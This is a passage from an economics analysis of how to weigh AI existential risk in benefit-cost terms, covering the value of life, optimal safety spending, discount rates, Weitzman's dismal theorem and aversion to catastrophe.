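Most of the caution in these results comes from setting γ at 2 or 3, which the evidence on how people value their own safety doesn't clearly support. The economist Danial Lashkari makes this point in conference slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. In this kind of model, a 1 percent rise in income raises the VSL by γ + 1/v percent. Studies put the actual increase at about 0.5 to 1 percent. Since 1/v is about 0.17, that implies a γ between 0.3 and 0.8.

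A γ of 2 also makes the VSL rise oddly fast with income. If AI made Americans five times richer, their VSL would rise 28-fold, from $10 million to about $283 million. If the VSL rose in proportion to income, it would be $50 million.

But a γ below 1 leads to conclusions that are harder to accept. In the second model with γ at 0.8, permanent growth of 10 percent would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls a similar result "unappealing" and cites it as a reason to prefer higher values. That is a fair reason, though it means choosing γ for the result it produces. Nobody has observed how a society five times richer than the United States values safety, so the VSL may rise faster at high incomes than it has so far. Until there is better evidence, an analyst should treat 4.9 percent as the result of one assumption about γ.

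The models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since either way each person has a 10 percent chance of dying. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects from the other side that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

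### How much to spend on making AI safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive regardless and asks what share of national income should be spent on reducing the danger. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans faced a roughly 0.3 percent risk of death and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by staying at home and shutting businesses. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so similar spending might be reasonable.

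Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. Lashkari adds that people could see what Covid did and what the precautions cost, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the spending would achieve. He suggests climate change as another comparison, and puts American spending on preventing it at 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

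s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the yearly consumption of $56,000 that this paper uses. Jones takes 1 percent as a reasonable figure for the risk and 0.01 as a low one for η:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent

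In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion, so 1.8 percent is about $560 billion a year.

The full model replaces the guess of 0.01 for η with a curve showing how the risk falls as spending rises. At baseline, half of the 1 percent risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The danger arrives after ten years, when someone who is 40 today has only 30 years left to lose, so V is about 120 after discounting. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This share is much higher than 1.8 percent mainly because spending reduces the risk more effectively in the full model, where η at the optimum is 0.275, about 27 times the value in the short formula.

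Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying the other inputs widely. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. None of these results count future generations. Including one as large as the present generation raises the baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

Spending nothing is best when

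ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP. At baseline W is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60 percent, and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money were a fifth as effective, the product would fall to 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

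### Ten years of spending at the price of one

These results look too high because they imply spending more than the risk reduction is worth to people. At baseline, people would pay at most 60 percent of one year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending in ten-year blocks but compares it with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, so it counts ten years of sacrifice as one. If all ten years are counted, T drops out of the condition, and spending nothing is best when ξ × W is below 1. At baseline it is 0.3. On the model's exact curve, even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

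The corrected model still supports large spending if the risk is higher. With the other inputs at baseline, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At a risk of 5 percent, the corrected model supports spending about 8.3 percent of GDP a year. Lashkari doubts how far the survey can be relied on, partly because the wording of the questions may have affected the answers.

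The correction also makes the short formula's 1.8 percent a total for the whole decade, which works out to about $56 billion a year. It would also raise the share of simulations in which the best amount is zero. The uncorrected figures have reached policymakers. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by a government minister, cites the 8 percent as the baseline result, although it is the average of the simulations.

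### How well money reduces the risk

Effectiveness is the weakest input because there is almost no evidence about it. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* very roughly estimates that lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percent would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. At $10 million per life, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points is worth $340 billion for 340 million Americans, which is far more than the low estimate but only about a tenth of the high one.

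An older shortcut ignores how effective the spending would be. In a 2004 book on catastrophes, Richard Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion. He counted 6 billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000. He then divided the world's yearly spending on a danger by the loss it would cause. For a very large asteroid, $4 million divided by $600 trillion is 1 in 150 million. Under this rule, spending should increase if the true yearly chance is much higher than that.

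*The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book, found faults in both how Posner valued lives and his rule for spending. Posner used $50,000 per life only for risks below one in a million, and $2 million for likelier ones. A smaller asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people therefore came out at $3 quadrillion, five times the cost of one that killed everybody. His spending rule works only if a 1 percent rise in spending always cuts the risk by 1 percent. In general, the right amount to spend is η times the probability times the loss, where η is the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in spending cuts the risk. This is essentially the short formula that Jones published 18 years later. If η is 0.01, Posner's rule recommends spending 100 times too much. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend is zero, however large the loss.

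Valuations of this size are still used. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who cite Posner, rank scenarios in which people lose control of AI by their economic cost, on a scale that goes up to $550 trillion, or about $69,000 for each of 8 billion people.

### A budget for preventing catastrophes

A government that has a list of measures to judge doesn't need a curve for all possible spending. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary benefit-cost analysis to such a list. They are responding to longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well and often argue for preventing catastrophes because so many people might live later. Shulman and Thornley think that argument is unsuitable for a democracy because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny cuts in risk. They argue that the interests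 of people alive now are enough to justify spending much more on prevention.

One analysis defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It starts from published estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. Since the analysis assumes a world population of at most 9 billion, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a global catastrophe this decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

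Their package includes vaccine research, a network that watches waterways and sewage for new germs, arms control, and research on AI safety. It costs $400 billion over ten years, and they assume that it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million lives on average. They use the Department of Transportation's lowest VSL at the time, $7 million, and discount at 7 percent as if every benefit came at the end of the decade:

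181,500 × $7 million / 1.07¹⁰ = about $646 billion

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes without counting future generations or foreigners.

Shulman and Thornley's figure of a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is a judgment, and they offer little evidence for it beyond saying that the bar is low. The package breaks even at 0.062 points, or about 1 chance in 1,600 of preventing a catastrophe. Their figure is far higher than the baseline in the previous model, where $400 billion would cut the risk by only about 0.0045 points. The two figures concern different dangers, but the 22-fold gap shows how little anyone knows about how much spending reduces risk.

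AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk, but for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion that the listed measures cost before rounding up. On its own, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Someone who believes that AI is a serious danger and that safety research has any real prospect of helping should easily accept that the chance is at least that high.

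A spending package can pass a benefit-cost test as a whole even if part of it costs more than it returns. Suppose $100 billion of the spending produces $550 billion of benefits and the other $300 billion produces only $96 billion. The whole package gains $246 billion, but the government would gain $450 billion by funding only the first part. Shulman and Thornley explain why later measures may reduce risk by less. If safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, either measure alone cuts a 1 percent risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Adding the second measure cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

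The reply to this objection is that the inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-point cut in risk a better estimate. With that cut, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. With a margin that large, every measure could plausibly pass a benefit-cost test on its own. But most of the margin comes from assuming a cut in risk five times as large, the least certain of these changes, and even a package with a high average return can contain a measure that does nothing. Settling the question would require estimating each measure's effect separately, which nobody has done.

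The argument is also weaker outside the United States. A country with a fifth of the population would get at most a fifth of the benefit, about $129 billion, from spending the same $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost, since all of them would be safer.

### Spending on safety and delaying release

A company or government cannot use any of these calculations to decide whether to hold a system back for 90 days. The first pair of models compares using AI with giving it up, the model of safety spending assumes that AI arrives on schedule, and the catastrophe budget lists things to buy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) similarly separates work on how much to spend from work on when to deploy, such as Nick Bostrom's 2026 work, which compares the safety gained by waiting with the dangers of waiting.

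Delaying AI can be better than releasing it now, even when releasing it now is better than never using it. Suppose the risk is 3 percent, γ is 2, and AI would bring 10 percent growth without lengthening lives. The highest acceptable risk is then 4.9 percent, so using the AI is better than never using it. But in an extension of the model that allows a one-year wait, waiting is better still if it lowers the risk below about 2.86 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, people would lose more by waiting a year, so the wait would have to lower the risk to about 2.4 percent. Jones leaves out both delay and safety research, and says that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling before applying calculations like these.

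*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause to the model. A coding error affected its first results. The corrected results, from August 2025, show that some pause is best for certain input values.

Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk of extinction would also affect how fast AI develops. For example, Gilson reports that one of Jones's ideas is to tax AI chips to fund safety research, which would also make the next model more expensive to build. An analyst would have to count both the research and the delay, and the value of the delay depends on what researchers learn in the extra time.

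## Choosing a discount rate

The costs of delaying an AI system begin at once, but much of the harm that a delay might prevent is years away. How the two compare depends on the discount rate. A loss of $1 trillion 50 years from now is worth $372 billion today at 2 percent a year, $228 billion at 3 percent and $34 billion at 7 percent. US guidance has recommended each of these rates at some point since 2023.

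### Market returns and the Ramsey formula

One way to choose a rate is to look at what investments earn. If money grows by 3 percent a year after inflation, a government that invests $228 billion today will have $1 trillion in 50 years. Spending more than $228 billion now to prevent a $1 trillion loss in 50 years would then be a poor use of the money. This method is hard to apply because investments earn different returns. Savers who buy government bonds earn much less than businesses earn on new factories, partly because of taxes and partly because factories are riskier.

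The other way is the Ramsey formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, which starts from people's wellbeing:

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is pure time preference (the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less simply because it comes later), g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and γ is relative risk aversion. If consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year and γ is 2, an extra dollar loses about 3 percent of its value each year because people are getting richer. Adding a time preference of 1 percent gives a discount rate of 4 percent. The British government uses this method with a time preference of 1.5 percent, a γ of 1 and growth of 2 percent, which gives 3.5 percent.

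In a comment on the draft American revision, Broughel (2023) objects that using market rates makes the ethical question of how much the future should count look like a scientific one. The Ramsey formula at least makes the ethical choice explicit, as the value of ρ. But an analyst can get almost any rate from the formula by choosing the inputs.

### The official American rates

Under the restored 2003 guidance, agencies must use discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent, as OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* confirms. The 3 percent rate is for effects on consumption, and the 7 percent rate reflects what businesses earn on capital.

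The 2023 revision replaced both the 3 percent and the 7 percent rates. Pizer and Prest (2025) explain that the revision lowered the 3 percent rate to 2 percent because market interest rates had fallen. In an appendix, OMB (2023) derived the new rate from 10-year Treasury yields between 1993 and 2022. These averaged 1.7 percent after inflation, and using a different inflation index added 0.3 points. In place of the 7 percent rate, analysts would count each dollar of lost investment as more than a dollar, since it would have produced extra consumption later, and then discount everything at 2 percent.

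In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), Cordes, who reviewed the draft for OMB, thinks 2 percent may be too low because the Federal Reserve deliberately held interest rates down for part of those 30 years. Cordes would use about 3 percent and also test 2 percent and 4 or 5 percent. *The Social Rate of Time Preference and the Social Discount Rate* (Moore and Vining 2018) recommends 3.5 percent for projects within one generation.

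Analysts can easily use the wrong official rate. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that in September 2025 EPA told users of its air-pollution software to use 3 and 7 percent, but the software still defaulted to 2 percent, so they had to enter the new rates by hand. Analysts could also mistakenly use the rates that OMB's director issued in March 2026 under a different document, Circular A-94, which run from 1.1 percent over three years to 2.0 percent over 30. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) states that these rates do not apply to regulatory analysis. They are for decisions such as whether the government should lease or buy a building.

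OIRA uses a separate method for the yearly ceilings on regulatory costs, converting every cost into equal annual payments that continue forever, at a 7 percent discount rate. A rule that delayed one AI release, at a one-time cost of $1 billion, would therefore use up $70 million a year of an agency's allowance.

### If AI makes people much richer

Suppose AI raises growth from 1.5 to 10 percent a year. With a time preference of 1 percent and a γ of 2, the Ramsey rate rises from 4 to 21 percent. The formula assumes continuous compounding, so a dollar t years away is worth e^(−rt) today. A gain of $1 trillion in 50 years is worth $135 billion today at the old growth rate, but only $28 million at the new one, because people growing richer at 10 percent a year would be almost 150 times as rich by then, and another $1 trillion would add little to their wellbeing.

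Lives do not lose value in this way, because richer people will pay more to protect them. As before, the VSL is V/u′(c), the value of a person's remaining life divided by the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. Writing c₀ for consumption today and cₜ for consumption in t years, the present value of preventing a death then is

e^(−ρt) × u′(cₜ)/u′(c₀) × V/u′(cₜ) = e^(−ρt) × V/u′(c₀)

The future value of a dollar, u′(cₜ), cancels out, leaving only time preference. Fast growth makes future money less valuable, but not future lives.

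The cancellation holds only if the analyst assumes that the VSL rises fast enough. Suppose a safety measure will prevent 1,000 deaths in ten years, and the VSL today is $10 million. At a 21 percent discount rate, preventing those deaths is worth $1.2 billion today if the VSL never rises, $3.3 billion if it rises in proportion to income, and $9.0 billion if it rises with the square of income. With a γ of 2, the formula requires the VSL to rise at least as fast as the square of income. The health department's assumption that the VSL rises in proportion to income fits a γ of about 1. An analyst who combined that assumption with a 21 percent discount rate would use two different values of γ and undervalue these lives by almost two-thirds.

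The decision also affects growth, which in turn affects the discount rate. The Ramsey rate is 21 percent if transformative AI is used and 4 percent if it is never used, so no single rate is right for both options. Jones avoids the problem by adding up wellbeing instead of discounted dollars. For a delay of a few months, the growth paths are nearly the same, so one rate is usually adequate.

Bond prices give some evidence of whether investors expect such growth. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who foresaw it would save less, because they would be rich later anyway, and that this would raise interest rates. With growth of 30 percent, a γ of 1 and a time preference of 1 percent, the interest rate after inflation would be 31 percent. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term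 rates tended to come before faster growth. Yet the American government's forecast for 2026 put the 30-year rate at only 2.0 percent after inflation.

The low rate suggests that investors do not expect explosive growth, but it is not proof. Chow and colleagues note that interest rates might stay low if AI made future incomes more uncertain, since people save more when they are worried. Rates might also stay low if AI produced so many new things to buy that extra money remained valuable.

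The bond market's reaction to new models is harder to explain. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term Treasury yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple model with a γ of 2, the average fall would mean either that expected consumption growth dropped by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, dropped by about 0.1 points. But yields might also have fallen because AI made Treasury bonds safer by improving the government's finances, or because it moved wealth to rich people, who save more of it. Andrews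 and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right. For now, 21 percent is better as a test of what happens if growth takes off than as a main estimate.

### Extinction risk as a discount rate

A benefit in 50 years is worth nothing if nobody is alive to enjoy it. If the hazard of extinction is 1 percent a year, humanity has a 60.5 percent chance of surviving 50 years. A gain of $1 trillion in 50 years is worth $372 billion today at a 2 percent discount rate. Accounting for the extinction risk reduces that to about $225 billion, almost the same as at a 3 percent rate with no risk. A constant hazard therefore works like an addition to the discount rate.

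Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, note that the time preference term in Britain's official discount rate already covers the chance of an event devastating enough to wipe out the returns from every policy. An analyst who used the British rate and also multiplied future benefits by the chance of surviving AI might count part of the same danger twice.

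The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare extinction with ordinary mortality in *The Paradox of Doom*. In their model, a selfish person discounts for both because either would end their consumption. Someone who cares about descendants as much as themselves, in a family of constant size, discounts only for extinction. If the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes is 1 percent and the yearly hazard of extinction rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, the selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.1 to 2 percent. The other person's rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent.

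Growiec and Prettner argue that this creates a paradox, because people who learn that extinction is more likely become more impatient and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it. They allow an exception only when people believe that a particular measure will reduce the risk, because they can then approve it and lower their discount rate at the same time.

In a benefit-cost analysis this exception should be the normal case, because the analyst estimates a separate hazard for each option. Part of the paradox remains, however, because greater danger still weakens the case for a safety measure that removes a fixed amount of risk. It strengthens the case for a measure that removes a fixed share. Suppose each year of human existence is equally valuable and time preference, ρ, is 1 percent. The whole future is then worth 1/(ρ + M) years, where M is the hazard. That is 91 years when M is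 0.1 percent and 50 years when M is 1 percent. Permanently lowering the hazard by 0.05 percentage points adds 4.3 years at the lower hazard but only 1.3 at the higher one. Permanently halving it adds 4.3 years at the lower hazard and 16.7 at the higher one.

The calculation also assumes that the danger never ends. If AI poses a 1 percent yearly hazard for only ten years, until people learn to control it, everything after that is worth about 10 percent less, however far away it is. The analyst should then add the hazard to the discount rate for those ten years only.

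### When the choice of rate matters

Many of the AI disasters people fear would occur within a few years, and over such a short time the official discount rates give similar answers. Suppose a delay costs $10 billion now and might prevent a $1 trillion loss. The table shows how many percentage points the delay must cut from the probability of that loss to break even.

| Discount rate | Loss in 3 years | Loss in 50 years |
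|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 3% | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 7% | 1.2 | 29.5 |

For the loss in three years, the choice of rate changes the required reduction in risk by about 15 percent. Estimates of how much a delay would reduce the risk could easily differ by a factor of ten or more, so arguing about the discount rate would be a poor use of time. In the household-finance example, the tests have a net benefit of $33 million at 3 percent and still have a net benefit of $12 million at 7 percent.

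The rate also has little effect on the cost of a short delay when the benefit is steady. Postponing a benefit of $400 billion a year by three months costs about $100 billion at 3 percent, $99 billion at 7 percent and $97 billion at 21 percent. If the $400 billion comes only once, the cost at those rates rises from $3 billion to $7 billion to $20 billion, because a higher rate takes more off the value of money received later. The earlier example of a benefit that grows by 5 percent a year forever has no finite answer at 3 percent, since the benefit grows faster than discounting shrinks it. An agency that has to report results at both official rates would need to decide when the growth stops.

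The choice of rate matters much more if the catastrophe would also prevent later generations from existing. Suppose again that each year of human existence is equally valuable. The whole future is then worth 50 times the value of one year at a rate of 2 percent, 33 times at 3 percent and 14 times at 7 percent. The years more than a century away make up 14 percent of the total at 2 percent, but only 0.1 percent at 7 percent. Extinction next year would therefore count as three and a half times as bad at 2 percent as at 7 percent.

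If the analyst instead discounts lives only for time preference, as the Ramsey formula implies, the total is 100 years at a time preference of 1 percent and 1,000 years at 0.1 percent. Analysts cannot infer the right rate from bond prices, because people not yet born don't buy bonds. The rate can also matter a lot for people alive today when AI might greatly extend their lives, and it changes the best launch dates in Bostrom's model of when to deploy superintelligence.

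### Rates that decline over time

Uncertainty about the right rate is a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. Suppose AI is equally likely to raise the Ramsey rate to 21 percent or leave it at 4 percent. The analyst should average the present values, not the rates. For a fixed sum of money one year away, this is the same as discounting at 12.1 percent. The equivalent rate falls to 9.3 percent for a sum ten years away and 5.4 percent for one 50 years away. At 21 percent, a sum 50 years away is worth almost nothing today, so nearly all of its expected present value comes from the case in which growth stays slow.

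OMB used the same reasoning in 2023. It simulated 100,000 possible paths for future interest rates and averaged the resulting present values. Its schedule stayed at 2 percent until 2079 and then fell in steps to 1.1 percent by 2164. A $1 trillion loss at the end of the 150-year schedule has a present value of $79 billion, compared with $51 billion at a constant 2 percent. The present value of a loss 50 years away is the same under both. Britain and France also use declining rates.

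Cordes accepts that declining rates have support but objects that the exact schedule is sensitive to assumptions about how uncertain future rates are, and that OMB's draft gave little justification for its version. The equivalent rate in the AI example is also sensitive to assumptions. If the chance of fast growth were 90 percent instead of 50 percent, the equivalent rate for a sum 50 years away would be 8.6 percent instead of 5.4 percent.

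### A zero rate for irreversible harm

In a comment for the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and colleagues support declining discount rates but argue that a zero rate may be necessary in a narrow set of cases, those involving irreversible harm. They reason that discounting assumes a resource is worth more today because people can invest it and have more later, which isn't possible with an extinct species. They cite the economist William Baumol, who in 1968 reserved low rates for such cases. Their proposal could cover some AI decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, which they say may be irreversible.

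The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell object that a zero rate can lead governments to postpone protective programmes. Suppose $100 million would save ten lives today. If the government invests it at 3 percent for 50 years, it will have $438 million, enough to save about 44 lives at the same cost per life. If a life counts equally at any date, waiting looks better, and the same reasoning will favour waiting again in 50 years. This objection is weaker for extinction, because money set aside for later can't prevent a catastrophe that has already happened.

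Unless the analyst allows for some hazard of extinction, a zero rate also makes the value of an endless future infinite, so any measure with the slightest chance of preventing extinction would be worth any cost. An analyst who applies a zero rate to people whom a released model might kill should also apply it to patients who die waiting for a cure.

Letting the VSL rise with income solves part of the problem without a special discount rate. At a discount rate of 3 percent, preventing a death 50 years from now counts 23 percent as much as preventing one today if the VSL never rises. It counts 61 percent as much if the VSL rises as fast as the Ramsey formula implies and time preference is 1 percent. The remaining gap comes entirely from time preference, and to close it, the analyst would have to argue that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs.

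## Handling rare disasters and aversion to catastrophe

A very unlikely and very large disaster is hard to include in a benefit-cost analysis, even if it could happen next year, when discounting would matter little. Its expected loss may depend entirely on the most extreme cases, which the analyst knows least about. People may also think that a million deaths at once are worse, or less bad, than a million separate deaths. A government that faces several large threats can also make mistakes by evaluating each one separately. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

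### When an expected loss has no limit

Suppose that releasing a model could cause a $10 billion loss with a chance of 1 in 100, and that each tenfold larger loss is five times less likely. A delay that costs $1 billion would prevent all of these losses. (The figures are invented.)

| Loss | Chance | Expected loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
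| $100 billion | 1 in 500 | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 2,500 | $0.4 billion | $0.7 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 12,500 | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 62,500 | $1.6 billion | $3.1 billion |

An analyst who ignores losses above $1 trillion as too speculative would release the model, but including the $10 trillion case would change the decision to delay. Each rarer case adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total keeps growing until losses reach some upper limit.

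Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved that ordinary statistical reasoning can lead to a total with no limit at all. The result is known as the dismal theorem. Let C be future consumption per person as a multiple of today's, and let y be its natural logarithm. If y followed a normal distribution and the analyst knew how widely it varied, extreme falls in consumption would be so rare that they would hardly matter. But the analyst has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, n, and no finite number can rule out a spread much wider than the data suggest. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a distribution with a fat tail:

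Probability density of y ∝ |y|^−(n + k), for very low y

where k measures how much the analyst knew beforehand. Meanwhile, with relative risk aversion of γ, the value of an extra dollar is C^−γ, or e^(−γy), which grows exponentially as y falls. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power of y, so the expected value of one more guaranteed dollar in the future is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but never thin enough.

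Weitzman wrote about climate change but included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of threats that might be comparable. He thought climate change was the most worrying but admitted that this might be little more than intuition. The theorem matters most when n and k are small, and both are very small for AI systems that escape human control.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes that people die if consumption falls below some minimum, and that this is a very large but finite loss. Let λ be the value of a society's survival per person, in years of consumption. With γ at 2, Weitzman's equations imply that people would give up a share w of one year's consumption to remove a probability q of the society's end:

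w = qλ/(1 + qλ)

| Chance of the end, q | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Studies of the value of individual lives imply a λ of roughly 100. Weitzman thinks the figure for a whole civilisation is presumably much higher, but nobody has measured it. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, a λ of 100 implies that people should give up 1 percent of a year's consumption, while a λ of 10,000 implies that they should give up half. Putting a finite value on survival therefore restores an answer, but that answer depends largely on the value chosen. Weitzman accepts this and says only that other ways of closing the model seem worse.

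### Replies to the dismal theorem

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem relies on the absurd assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nobody would agree to that, so the loss from zero consumption must be finite.

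Nordhaus adds that a fat tail alone does not produce an infinite loss. With γ at 2, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth 100 times as much. In Nordhaus's simplified version of the model, the expected value of that dollar is finite as long as each further tenfold fall is more than 100 times less likely than the last. Nordhaus also examined past collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not seem fat enough for the theorem to apply. *Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to estimates of climate damage from three widely used models. Two gave the theorem no support, and the third supported it only at low discount rates. Neither finding is very reassuring about AI, because the historical record contains no disaster of the kind people fear.

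Other critics argue that the theorem has little bearing on how much to spend. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) reviews work by John Horowitz, Andreas Lange and Larry Karp, who point out that the first dollar set aside for the future can be infinitely valuable even if the next is not. Suppose people consume one unit today and expect to consume one unit later, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of having nothing later. With γ at 2 and no discounting, the best amount to store is only about 3 percent of today's consumption.

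Millner replies that this assumes people can move consumption into the future with certainty. Stored food would be useless if humanity went extinct. If a policy only makes a catastrophe less likely, as most AI safety measures do, the infinity can return, because halving every probability in an unbounded tail still leaves an infinite expected loss. An analyst could then not say that the safer option was better.

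Among the criticisms Millner reviews, only the claim that the theorem uses the wrong utility function succeeds. Analysts who accept that a catastrophe causes a finite loss must still decide how large that loss should be, and asking individuals may not settle this. Millner shows that a society that adds up its members' preferences could treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad even if none of them does, because a tiny minority of extremely cautious people can dominate the total.

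An analyst can often make a decision without resolving this. Nordhaus describes a planner who decides how far from a fault line people may build. The planner first considers only earthquakes likely to occur once in 100 years, then once in 1,000 years, and so on, and checks whether the best distance keeps changing. In the table of AI losses, the advice switches from release to delay at $10 trillion and never switches back, so the analyst does not need to know how much worse the losses could get. This shortcut works because the delay in that example carries no risk of extreme losses.

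### Whether deaths that come together count for more

A million people might each face a 1 percent risk of death from a single event that would kill them all, or from separate causes such as unrelated accidents. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 in both cases. The separate risks would almost certainly cause between 9,500 and 10,500 deaths, while the shared risk would cause either zero or a million. At $10 million per life, ordinary benefit-cost analysis values both dangers at $100 billion.

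Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for less variation in the possible number of deaths, and catastrophe acceptance as the opposite. Both can be reasonable. The American president and vice president travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling thought that a family of four choosing among four planes, one of them defective, should fly together. Each member would have the same chance of survival either way, and they would be far less likely to mourn one another.

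Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that wanting to share risks equally can lead to catastrophe acceptance. Suppose one policy is certain to kill a particular person and spare another. A fairer policy gives each an independent 50 percent chance of death. The first policy always causes one death, but the fairer one has a 25 percent chance of killing both people and a 25 percent chance of killing neither. Someone who prefers the fairer policy and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths must therefore prefer a more spread-out number of deaths. To be consistent, that person must also choose a 1 percent chance of a million deaths over a million independent 1 percent risks of one death each.

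The conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe depends on the risks being independent. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, both face a 50 percent risk and exactly one dies. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, note that Keeney's assumption of independence limits his result's relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend the result to linked risks. An AI disaster would probably harm many people through the same failure, so a concern for fairness does not by itself commit a regulator to accepting such a disaster.

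Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, proposed a way to build catastrophe aversion into a measure of welfare. If each survivor counts as one and each death as zero, the welfare of a group with n survivors is

W = [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε

A positive ε makes each further death worse than the last. The shared risk to a million people is about 1.7 times as bad as the separate risks if ε is one in a million, and about 2,100 times as bad if ε is one in 100,000. The formula also makes the value of saving someone depend on how many others are alive, including people the decision does not affect. Rheinberger and Treich report that many scholars find this objectionable.

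Surveys do not show that people want this kind of aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results on choices about lives, of which 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67 percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20 percent thought the single accident was worse. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) reported an early exception in a note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*. Of the 118 people they asked, 100 would rather sacrifice one unidentified person in a group of 100 than expose everyone to a 1-in-100 risk. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose to share the risk.

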